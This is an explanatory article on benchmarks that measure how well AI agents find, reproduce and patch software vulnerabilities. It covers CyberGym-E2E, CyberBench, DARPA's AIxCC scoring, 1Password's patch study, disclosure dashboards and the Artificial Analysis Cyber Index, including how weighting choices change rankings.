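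CyberGym-E2E doesn't measure false alarms either. The agent can test as many suspected flaws as its budget allows, and only the PoC it finally submits is scored. Every success is therefore a demonstrated crash, but an agent that spent an hour on flaws that don't exist scores the same as one that found the real flaw immediately.

### CyberBench's separate tracks

An end-to-end test can't measure an agent's repair skill if the agent never finds a flaw. *CyberBench* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, scores the two skills separately. Its 60 PoC tasks provide the source code and a compiled fuzz target but no description of the flaw. Its 56 patch tasks provide the original PoC and the sanitizer's report, so an agent that is bad at finding flaws can still score well on repair.

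The rules for a valid PoC are stricter than in CyberGym-E2E. Where a reliable comparison is possible, the input must crash the vulnerable version but not the maintainers' fixed version. An agent that finds a different, still unfixed flaw would therefore normally fail here, though it would get credit in CyberGym-E2E. On the patch track, the repaired program must not crash on the original PoC and must behave like the maintainers' version on hidden inputs.

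All the models run in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. On 5 November 2026, a model listed as Wonder led with 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86%. Each PoC or patch changes the overall score by a little under one percentage point, so three tasks separate first place from third.

Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which may explain some surprisingly low scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36% with ordinary access and 74.58% in an entry marked "CVP", which presumably stands for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. GPT-6 Astra, which came within three points of the lead on CWE-bench, scored only 41.07%.

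The refusals were probably mostly on the PoC track. The published scores fit a plain average of the two tracks, and GPT-6 Astra's score matches no PoCs and 46 of the 56 patches. Other combinations, such as 15 PoCs and 32 patches, give the same score. But the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max also fit zero PoCs, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If these models did produce no PoCs, the average makes models that repair well look mediocre because they wouldn't or couldn't write a crashing input.

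### Is writing a PoC defensive?

A crashing input is often a step towards a working exploit, but it is not one itself. Artificial Analysis includes reproduction in its Cyber Index and leaves out exploitation, so it treats a PoC as defensive.

The best reason to ask an agent for a proof of concept (PoC) is that it gives a maintainer something to check. A report claiming that the preview handler might overflow could take hours to investigate, while an input that crashes it takes seconds to run. The maintainer can run the same input again after the repair and keep it as a test in case the flaw returns. These uses don't require an exploit that turns the crash into control of the machine.

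The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides some evidence on how well PoCs separate real flaws from false alarms. In the 2025 final, the organisers sent the competing systems 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2026) reports that the system from the security company Trail of Bits endorsed a report only when it had a matching PoC. It endorsed one report, correctly. Team Atlanta's system used a similar rule and endorsed eight reports, but two of them were false, and it endorsed those because it had matched real crashes to the wrong reports. Of two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement, one judged nine of the 13 reports correctly and the other ten.

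These numbers are small, but they show the limits of a PoC as validation. A PoC proves that something is wrong with the program, but not that a particular explanation is right. Failure to produce a PoC doesn't prove that a report is false, since the flaw may be hard to trigger.

The argument against calling PoCs defensive is that writing one takes skills that attackers also need. The agent has to work out how outside input reaches the faulty code and what values will trigger the flaw, as an exploit writer does before trying to gain control. In CyberGym's easiest setting, the agent gets the developers' patch and has to produce an input that crashes the old version, which is the same task an attacker faces after reading a security update. In some cases, such as the OpenBSD flaw, the crash is already an attack.

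Reproduction tests can also find flaws in current software. When the CyberGym researchers ran agents' PoCs against the latest versions of the projects, they found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such findings help maintainers if they learn of them before attackers do. Shi and colleagues limit the risk in CyberGym-E2E by including only flaws that developers had already disclosed and fixed, but they acknowledge that better agents could make attacks easier.

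A PoC is best treated as defensive evidence, though producing one takes partly offensive skill. Maintainers have good reason to ask for one, and a benchmark that rewards PoCs still leaves out the most dangerous step, building an exploit. But a high PoC score is also evidence that a model could help an attacker, so presenting it as a measure of defence alone is misleading. Separate tracks like those in CyberBench at least let readers see which skill a model has.

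### Does reproduction improve repair?

A PoC could improve a repair by showing the agent where to look and letting it test each change, but it could also encourage the agent to stop after suppressing one crash. In the comparison by Le and colleagues, giving an agent a readable PoC helped it stop many more Go crashes but pass the maintainers' tests only slightly more often. The result does not show whether the agent would have learned more by writing the PoC itself.

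The CyberGym-E2E results are not a fair test of whether writing a proof of concept (PoC) helps an agent repair a flaw. GPT-5.4 repaired 97% of the flaws for which it had produced a PoC, compared with 87.1% in the patch-only setting. But the 97% excludes every task in which it found nothing, and those were probably harder. The agent could also choose which flaw to repair, and its patch had to stop only its own PoC. A fair comparison would give agents the same flaws and descriptions, and require a randomly chosen half of them to produce a PoC before writing a patch.

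DARPA had to decide how much credit to give in its challenge for repairing a flaw without reproducing it. In the final, seven teams' systems searched and repaired C and Java projects for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had injected most of the flaws. DARPA called a PoC a "proof of vulnerability", and in the semifinal teams had to submit each patch with one they had found themselves. This requirement disadvantaged systems that repaired flaws well but struggled to find them.

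For the final, DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025) removed the requirement. A PoC earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and both lost value as the deadline approached. A team that correctly linked the two earned a bonus of half their combined value. For immediate submissions, the possible scores were therefore:

- Patch alone: 6
- PoC, patch and correct link: 2 + 6 + (2 + 6)/2 = 12

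A team could earn half the points for a flaw by patching it, even if the team had never triggered it. The organisers could grade such a patch because they tested it against every known PoC for the flaw, including their own and those from rival teams, and the patch had to stop them all to earn credit. This also gave teams a reason to find inputs that others had overlooked. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a PoC could get past a competitor's patch and lower that competitor's accuracy.

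The rules discouraged guessing by multiplying a team's score on each project by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its score, but one that was right a quarter of the time lost about 32%. This left room for some speculative patches.

Three teams cautiously tried patching without a PoC. The security company Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such a patch and considered how well its earlier patches had done. Another team's system waited until half the time had passed, and the third's until 30 minutes before the deadline. Theori and the team called All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had patch accuracies of 31.7% and 23.3%, compared with 83.8% for Team Atlanta, the winner. The competition study attributes the low figures to bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects rather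 than to the missing PoCs. The bursts probably occurred because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

Patching without a PoC sometimes worked. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports 11 patches for previously unknown flaws in real Java code, three of them made without a PoC. In shadowsocks, a program for bypassing internet censorship, the organisers had planted the same overflow in five places in one large function. Three systems recognised the pattern and fixed every copy, including those they had never triggered. An agent that understands one faulty handler on the file server could likewise fix the other two.

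Even with a PoC, agents wrote many bad patches. The *SoK* study of the competition gave the organisers' PoCs to Claude Code and a simple patching agent, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches suppressed the crash without repairing its cause, and others introduced new bugs. The more accurate systems in the competition tended to test patches against several PoCs, fuzz the repaired program or have a model review its own work.

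A system that waits for a PoC before repairing a flaw will leave in place any flaw it can't trigger, even if the fault is visible in the code. Four flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files, went unrepaired because no system triggered them. At least one was hidden behind an easier flaw that made the program hang before testing could reach it.

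## Do high scores mean patches that maintainers can use?

A benchmark grades a patch when the agent submits it, but maintainers still have to read the patch, decide whether to trust it and get it to their users. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of its attempts in CWE-bench. However, when the password-manager company 1Password tested two older models on six recent flaws in widely used software, 26% of their patches were fully successful.

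### Six difficult flaws

For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious flaws in open-source software whose official fixes had changed several files, functions or routes through the code. They were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

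The researchers had trusted access to ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and gave both models the code and a description of each flaw. They wrote nine prompts per flaw, which differed in style, instructions and accuracy. Some gave the wrong cause or recommended the wrong repair. The agents also worked in three modes: writing a patch in one go, revising it with feedback from a validator, or exploring freely. With 20 attempts at each combination, the total was

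6 flaws × 2 models × 9 prompts × 3 modes × 20 attempts = 6,480

The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent had looked for the published fix, which left 6,080. A patch succeeded if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no mistaken change to the program's behaviour. The table combines figures from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*:

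| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

Many patches closed only some of the vulnerable routes. Others rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, or replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones.

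More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were also fragile. In Spring AI, a framework for adding AI models to Java applications, user text could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often altered selected characters in the text to block the known attack, but a differently written input might still reach the component. The sound repair was to replace the component with a restricted version. According to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, only 17% of all the patches were robust repairs.

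### Errors in the grading

Most of the grades came from language models. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model also graded it, and the researchers averaged the two grades. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) is a hostile blog post, but it takes its main objections from the paper itself. It reports that the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, the graders compared patches with the maintainers' first fix, which contained a counting error that the maintainers corrected one commit later. The same error appeared in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it in 24.

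Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. If the graders had marked all 224 as clean fixes, correcting that would lower the 26% to about 22%. These mistakes made the models look better, so harsh grading probably doesn't explain the low score, although other errors could have made them look worse.

The post also objects that the study has no human comparison. The maintainers' faulty first fix for Copy Fail shows that experts find these repairs hard too. The earlier estimate, that about 12% of security patches are defective, is for ordinary patches, so it doesn't show how often people would fail on these six.

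Six flaws are also too few for a precise estimate, however many times the agents attempt each one. 1Password reports that success varied considerably between them. If the success rates for individual flaws had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average would be

20 / √6 ≈ 8 points

Treating the 6,080 attempts as independent would give a misleading standard error of about 0.6 points.

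1Password has reason to want a striking result. It sells security products and advertises them on the study's web page, and the study was the first from its new research unit. But the company has released all 6,480 patches and its testing software, so outsiders can check the grades.

### Why 26% and 67% can both be right

The two percentages come from different tests:

| | FLAWED | CWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
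| Flaws | Six recent CVEs with complex fixes | 250 injected flaws of 185 types |
| Information about the flaw | A description, sometimes wrong | None beyond a threat model |
| Model behind the score | Average of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Grader | Mainly language models | Attack tests and functionality tests |
| Mistaken change in behaviour | Counts as a failure | Counts as a failure if a test exposes it |

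How changed behaviour is treated could account for much of the gap. If all of those changes had gone unnoticed, the success rate in FLAWED would have been 46.1%. CWE-bench's functionality tests would presumably have caught some of them, so a comparable figure is between 26% and 46%.

It is less clear how much the misleading prompts mattered. In the results 1Password revised in October, models succeeded 31% of the time with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. On those figures, removing the misleading prompts would raise the average by only about five points. But in August, TechRadar had reported a 65% success rate with correct guidance, and at that rate the misleading prompts would explain nearly the whole gap. 1Password didn't explain the change in its October summary. The figure for incorrect guidance stayed at about 15%, so the evidence that wrong advice does harm is stronger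 than the evidence for how much good advice helps.

FLAWED also used older models and ran ChatGPT 5.5 at medium effort, while CWE-bench used high effort throughout. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study left out Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were stronger at security work. 1Password acknowledges that its cost limits and default tool settings may have hurt the agents' performance.

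However, agents in CWE-bench had to find the flaw before they could repair it, which should have lowered their scores. To find out how much each difference affects the scores, researchers would have to run the same agents on both sets of flaws and grade the patches the same way.

### How many reported flaws get fixed?

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partner organisations had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The company also scans open-source projects itself. The public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) follows the findings from those scans, and on 2 November it showed these totals:

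| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but maintainers had patched only 12% of what they received. Some of the 629 patched flaws may not be among the 6,009 confirmed ones, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without outside review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed total also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

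This low rate is weak evidence of how well models write patches, since the dashboard counts fixes that maintainers created. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The company expected many more patches as the usual 90-day disclosure period ran out. In November, about seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch, although some reports were only days old and Anthropic may have missed fixes that projects released unannounced.

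Maintainers also consider fewer flaws urgent than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their ratings of findings that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The security contractors mentioned earlier agreed with Claude far more often, but maintainers know better how people use their software. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information for ranking vulnerabilities. He also found that the detailed ledger behind the dashboard listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421, so the totals need some caution.

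Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The account doesn't include the number of reports that remained open, so these figures don't give a repair rate.

Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to decide which bugs matter. If a sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla's engineers assume an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort and rate it as serious. They rated 180 of the 271 bugs high this way. This approach keeps them from dismissing a dangerous bug by mistake and leaves more time for repairs, but it requires enough engineers to fix everything that might be dangerous. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026)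 notes that many open-source projects have far fewer resources.

### Who writes and reviews the patches?

People did much of the repair work in these programmes. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and Mozilla credits the models with finding bugs and writing test cases, not with writing the patches. Others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. A high count of fixed bugs therefore mostly reflects the work of Mozilla's engineers and the models' ability to find flaws.

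Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, offers maintainers patches as well as reports. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers check every finding before it reaches a maintainer. They then develop the patches with help from OpenAI's models, and the maintainers decide what to accept.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers submitted 64 sets of changes in the first week and maintainers accepted 37. Many of these added tests, tools or features instead of fixing vulnerabilities. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, preferred to write all eight fixes themselves and finished within hours.

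A later tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 72 codebases:

| Status | Issues |
|---|---|
| Patch accepted | 472 |
| Patch submitted and still open | 207 |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 |
| All reported issues | 2,055 |

Maintainers had accepted 70% of the 679 patches, but this figure is not comparable to a benchmark success rate. The total includes only accepted and open patches, so it leaves out any that maintainers rejected, and engineers had checked the work before maintainers saw it. One maintainer wrote that the patches needed only minor changes, which is encouraging, though Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

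Google's CodeMender comes closest to an agent that writes its own patches. Open-source projects accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months, according to its developers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). At that time, human researchers reviewed every patch before Google submitted it (Google DeepMind, 2025). The figure of 72 was reported without a count of failed or rejected patches, and Google gave no new total when it opened CodeMender to customers in July 2026.

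*Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes the customer version of CodeMender, which builds an exploit in an isolated environment to confirm a flaw, then writes and tests a patch. A language model checks that the program still works, and a developer has to approve the change. The product therefore relies on building exploits, a step that repair benchmarks leave out, to decide which flaws deserve attention.

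Google's Chrome team uses AI to draft patches, review them and write tests, and engineers review the results. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that two consecutive Chrome versions fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The total doesn't separate patches that AI drafted from those that people wrote.

A benchmark score gives at least a rough idea of how much reviewing an agent creates. If each patch has an independent chance p of being sound, a reviewer has to read 1/p patches on average to find a good one:

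- At 26%, the reviewer reads about 3.8 patches.
- At 67.1%, the reviewer reads about 1.5.

These figures are optimistic because failures cluster on particular flaws, as they did in CWE-bench. In FLAWED, producing a patch and running the automatic checks cost $2 to $3 on average, excluding the work of confirming that the patch closes the flaw. The programmes' totals don't include how long reviewers spent on each patch or how much they rewrote.

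Tim Jarrett of the code-security company Veracode told CyberScoop that teams should review an AI patch like any other change. He also expects there will be so much code that some review must be automated, preferably with a tool other than the one that wrote the patch. FLAWED gives a reason to be cautious about automated review, because its two grading models missed most of the counting errors even though both graded every patch.

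### From a report to a protected user

Most repair benchmarks begin with a flaw that someone has already confirmed or that the designers planted. Maintainers must first sort through a pile of reports, removing duplicates, rejecting false alarms and correcting exaggerated severity ratings. Trail of Bits found that removing duplicates was the easiest of these tasks to automate. Models tended to rate everything as critical unless they had explicit guidance, and giving them a project's own security documentation greatly reduced false alarms. The threat model in CWE-bench gives agents similar guidance.

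Even an organised process like Anthropic's can let duplicate reports through. Its November totals for reported and acknowledged findings were lower than October's, largely because the company had discovered that many of its reports described the same flaws as others.

There are further delays after a maintainer accepts a patch. Google lists five steps for a Chrome bug: someone finds it, the team assesses it, the team fixes it, Google releases an update, and the user restarts the browser to apply it. Benchmarks measure how well an agent fixes bugs and sometimes how well it finds them, but the user is protected only after the restart.

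Suppose the file server is an open-source product. Its maintainers take ten days to confirm a report, 14 to write a patch, 21 to release it and another 15 to get a typical user to install it:

10 + 14 + 21 + 15 = 60 days

If an agent writes a perfect patch on the first day, the total falls to 46 days. Even with an agent that scores 100% on a repair benchmark, the user would be exposed for more than three-quarters of the original time.

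The 36 days between publishing the patch and installing it don't change, and they may be the most dangerous, because attackers can learn from a public patch. Google calls this delay the "patch gap". According to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, fixes in Chrome's public code typically take weeks to reach the version most people use. If an agent writes patches faster but the release process doesn't speed up, users will be waiting for more public fixes.

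Maintainers can withhold the details of a flaw while users install the fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who update slowly. The usual disclosure rules that Anthropic follows allow about 45 days between a patch and publication of the details. These delays hide the explanation of a flaw, but anyone can still see the changed code in an open-source program.

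On its dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. In its glossary, however, it requires only that the patch has been merged into the project's code. Under this looser definition, some of the 629 patched flaws may not yet have a fix that users can install.

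## How does the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index combine its benchmarks?

Each benchmark described so far covers part of the process of finding an unknown flaw and protecting users from it. The benchmarks also differ in the models, harnesses and spending limits they use, which makes it hard for a company to compare models across them. Artificial Analysis launched its Cyber Index on 25 September 2026 to provide a single comparison. The index is meant to show how well a model can support an organisation's own security team and how much the model costs to run.

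### The alliance behind the index

The index launched with the Cyber Index Alliance, a group of companies that advise on its design and may contribute tests or research. Collinear AI contributed CWE-bench and Vercel contributed DeepsecBench, both as private tests. The other two launch partners, IBM and NVIDIA, advise on scope and method. Artificial Analysis publishes the results and has invited other organisations to join the alliance.

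The third test, CyberGym-E2E, comes from Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley RDI is not one of the launch partners. The software flaws in the test and their fixes are public, so models may have seen them in training. That is much less likely with the two private tests.

### The three parts

Artificial Analysis labels each part with the skills it tests, partly to see what the index leaves out:

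| Part | Tasks | Finding | Reproducing | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | 120 held-out tasks | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepsecBench-AA | A list of confirmed findings in application code | Yes | No | No |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | 131 tasks, one per project | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three parts require the agent to find flaws, and none provides a known flaw to repair. A model that writes excellent patches but is bad at finding flaws will therefore score poorly on all three. CyberBench avoids this by scoring repair on a separate track.

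In the company's other tests, the suffix "AA" marks its own version of someone else's benchmark. AutomationBench-AA, for example, is based on a benchmark from the software company Zapier, in which models complete office tasks across several apps. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 tasks and gives no credit for a task if the model breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. The three security tests also differ from the published versions, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

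CWE-Bench-AA has 120 tasks covering all ten OWASP categories. Collinear AI's first public version, from earlier in September, had 100 tasks, and the version in the November paper has 250, of which 150 are held out. These totals don't show how much the three sets overlap. The choice of tasks could affect scores considerably. Collinear AI reported that 18 tasks in the first version remained unsolved, whereas only 20 of the 250 tasks were unsolved in November, although the November agents were also newer. The 67.1% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored in the paper is therefore not its score on CWE-Bench-AA.

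The agents may also start with different information. In the paper, they receive a threat model that doesn't name the weakness. Artificial Analysis says the agents look for a vulnerability in "a described area of concern", which may be another name for the threat model. If the area is narrower than the threat model, the task is easier. An agent told to examine how the file server handles file names has much less to search than one told only that visitors must not read private files.

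DeepsecBench-AA compares the agent's reports with findings that Artificial Analysis describes as expert-verified. Ubl and Dodds said only that people judged the findings in Vercel's own version, which contains 231 findings from 50 files. Artificial Analysis doesn't give the number of findings or files in its overview of the three parts, so the two versions may differ in size.

The full CyberGym-E2E benchmark has 920 tasks from 139 projects. Artificial Analysis uses one task from each of 131 projects, which stops a few projects with many recorded crashes from dominating the result. This also reduces the cost of testing a model from up to $9,200 to up to $1,310, assuming the $10 limit per task used in the benchmark's main experiments. Every task still involves a memory-safety flaw in C or C++ code.

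Smaller task sets give less precise scores. If an agent attempts each of 131 independent tasks once and passes 60%, the 95% margin is about plus or minus eight points. With 920 independent tasks it would be about three, although tasks from the same project are probably not fully independent. The margin for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 250 tasks of CWE-bench is about five points, and it would grow to about seven on 120 similar tasks, even with four attempts at each.

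### Reproduction without a working exploit

Models work from source code in all three parts, as an engineer auditing her own company's application would. Artificial Analysis does not ask them to build a working exploit, but what it calls the defensive loop includes finding vulnerabilities, reproducing and validating them, and then patching them.

The three parts differ in how close they come to an attack. The agent must write a report in DeepsecBench-AA and a patch in CWE-Bench-AA. Only CyberGym-E2E-AA requires it to show that it can trigger the flaw. In the published version of that benchmark, the agent only has to cause a crash, so the task fits the rule against building exploits. That rule limits only what the agent must produce, though, and writing a proof of concept (PoC) still takes skills that are partly offensive.

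The index is also limited by its reliance on source code. Security teams often depend on commercial products whose code they cannot see, or need to test a running system for configuration mistakes. None of the three parts measures how well a model would help with either task.

### What Artificial Analysis does in its other indexes

Artificial Analysis does not state the weights of the three parts, the harness, the number of attempts per task or whether a safety block counts as a failure in the launch article's introduction and overview. It shows the scores in charts, not in the text, and refers readers to a methodology page and a live leaderboard. The rules for its other indexes show how much these choices can vary, but the Cyber Index may follow different rules.

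The Cyber Index may not weight its benchmarks equally, since Artificial Analysis doesn't do so in its main Intelligence Index. That index gives a quarter of the total to each of four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), but the weights within a category are often unequal. Its two coding tests, for example, count for 15% and 10% of the total.

Artificial Analysis has six other indexes for particular professions, and it weights each ability based on how often it comes up in the work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to long office tasks and only 5% to reading long documents. Applying the same approach to security would require estimating how often teams search for flaws, reproduce them and repair them. That estimate would be hard to turn into weights for the three existing parts, because two of them score finding and patching together as a single pass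 or fail.

The number of attempts per question also varies, from one to five, and the company generally reports pass@1. More attempts reduce the effect of luck on any one task, but they don't help if the chosen tasks happen to suit one model.

The harness could matter more. Artificial Analysis describes the Cyber Index as a measure of "model capability", which would be consistent with running every model in the same harness. Its separate Coding Agent Index compares combinations of agents, models and settings. For one test of office work, the company runs the models in its own harness, Stirrup. A shared harness makes models easier to compare, but a buyer may get different results from the developer's own coding tool, as BountyBench showed.

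Safety blocks need different treatment in security tests than in most others. In its general tests, Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times. If every available provider blocks a question, the model's score may fall, but Artificial Analysis considers the effect too small to matter. On CyberBench, however, approved access appears to have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 19 points. The Cyber Index chart marks safety blocks separately from successes, so readers can see when a low score may be due more to a model's restrictions than to its skill.

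### From three scores to one

The basic calculation is a weighted average:

index = w₁C + w₂D + w₃G

C, D and G are the scores on CWE-Bench-AA, DeepsecBench-AA and CyberGym-E2E-AA, and the three weights add up to 1. The following example uses an invented model, invented results and equal weights, and it assumes that DeepsecBench-AA uses Vercel's published formula.

The model attempts every task once. It passes 72 of the 120 tasks in CWE-Bench-AA:

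C = 100 × 72/120 = 60.0

In DeepsecBench-AA, 90% of its reports are right (P = 0.9), and it finds 30% of the listed flaws (R = 0.3):

D = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R) = 100 × 1.35 / 3.9 = 34.6

It passes 79 of the 131 tasks in CyberGym-E2E-AA:

G = 100 × 79/131 = 60.3

The index value is then

(60.0 + 34.6 + 60.3) / 3 = 51.6

The index combines the percentages of tasks passed on CWE-Bench-AA and CyberGym-E2E-AA with a DeepsecBench score calculated from precision and recall, so it is not a success rate. A value of 51.6 doesn't mean that the model would repair about half of the flaws in a company's software.

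Suppose the provider blocked 20 of the 131 CyberGym-E2E-AA attempts. If blocks count as failures, the index stays at 51.6. If the evaluator excludes them, G becomes 79/111, or 71.2%, and the index rises to 55.3. Four models on the published CWE-bench were within three points of one another, so a difference of this size could change the order of the leading models.

Excluding blocks would be harder in DeepsecBench-AA. A model that declines to examine a file submits no reports on it, so its recall falls while its precision may stay the same. To correct for this, the evaluator would have to remove that file's flaws from the list used to score that model, which would then be tested on a different set of flaws from the other models.

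### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis also plots the index and each of its parts against cost per task. Cost may matter more to a buyer than a small lead in the scores, since the agents on CWE-bench differed far more in cost than in score.

The meaning of "task" is less clear for DeepsecBench-AA than for the other two benchmarks. In Vercel's own runs, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest listed effort cost $55.98 to examine 50 files, or about $1.12 per file. A reader comparing the three charts would need to know whether a task is one file or the whole search.

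Cost also depends on caching. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and an agent sends much of the same text again at every step. To calculate cost for the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis combines the amount of text each provider reports with ongoing measurements of how often the discount is available. If it did the same for the Cyber Index, a model's cost could change even if its price and behaviour stayed the same.

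### Gaps and planned additions

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index covers only finding and repairing vulnerabilities with access to the source code. Its planned additions include incident response and writing new code.

Incident response means working out what happened during an attack, containing it and restoring the affected systems. On the file server, this might begin with a log full of requests containing `../`. The agent would have to establish which requests succeeded, what the attacker read and whether other machines were affected, none of which it could learn by patching the three handlers.

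Artificial Analysis already tests something similar outside security. In ITBench-AA, a model receives a recorded snapshot of a computing system that has gone wrong and has to identify the cause. The 59 scenarios can be graded because the causes are known. A security version could use the same method, but an attacker may have deleted or falsified some of the evidence, so the test would also need to measure how well a model handles unreliable records.

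A test of new code would reward a model for not creating flaws. For example, SusVibes has agents rewrite features that once had a vulnerability.

Adding a part to the index would change every model's score. If the invented model above scored 20 on a new incident-response test, and all four parts had equal weight, its index would fall from 51.6 to 43.7 even though its abilities had not changed. Scores from different versions of the index would not be comparable unless Artificial Analysis recalculated the old ones. Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for general ability, which places models released years apart on one scale using item response theory, the approach behind the Rasch model.

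The index launched as version 1. On 19 November 2026, Artificial Analysis still described it as combining three evaluations from the same three sources, so the larger version of CWE-bench had not been added as a separate part. The company's list of indexes doesn't give the Cyber Index's version number or the members of the alliance, so it doesn't show whether either has changed.

NVIDIA's later work with Artificial Analysis concerns a separate product, the Safety Index. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that this index now includes a risk classification developed by NVIDIA and Microsoft. The index tests models on harmful and legitimate requests to check that stronger safeguards don't make them less useful. It could help a security team interpret the safety blocks in the Cyber Index, but it does not measure whether a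 model can find or repair a flaw.

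## What can one index number hide?

Someone has to choose the weights in an index, and the choice can decide which model comes first. Suppose two invented models, A and B, take three tests like those in the Artificial Analysis index:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and patching | 66 | 60 |
| Finding flaws | 30 | 40 |
| Finding, reproducing and patching crashes | 52 | 46 |
| Index with equal weights | 49.3 | 48.7 |
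| Index with double weight on the second test | 44.5 | 46.5 |

A leads by six points on the first and third tests, and B leads by ten on the second. If the second test has weight w and the other two share the rest in any proportion, A's lead in the index is

6(1 − w) − 10w = 6 − 16w

A ranks first when w is below 37.5%, and B ranks first when it is above. Equal weights, at 33.3%, therefore put A first. The right weighting depends on the user, so no measurement can determine it. A team whose engineers write their own patches mainly needs a model that finds flaws, so it should prefer B. A team that wants finished patches may prefer A.

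Giving every test equal weight is also a judgement. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a leaderboard that weights nine tests equally. Seven cover language tasks and two compare models with human behaviour, so language makes up seven-ninths of the score. In the Artificial Analysis index, all three parts test finding vulnerabilities but only one tests reproducing them, so weighting the parts equally would not weight the skills equally.

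The imbalance can be much larger. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines tests of attack, defence, knowledge and privacy, including 117 hacking puzzles and more than 10,000 knowledge questions. Models scored about 70% on knowledge but only 20–40% in matches where they had to attack and defend at once. An average over all items would be near 70% and would barely reflect the matches.

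### Rescaled scores and added tests

Designers sometimes rescale scores before averaging them, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a common formula:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest scores are those of the models tested, so the result depends on which models take part. Suppose a weak third model, C, scores 36, 35 and 22 on the three tests:

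| Average of rescaled scores, equal weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B tested | 0.67 | 0.33 | – |
| All three tested | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

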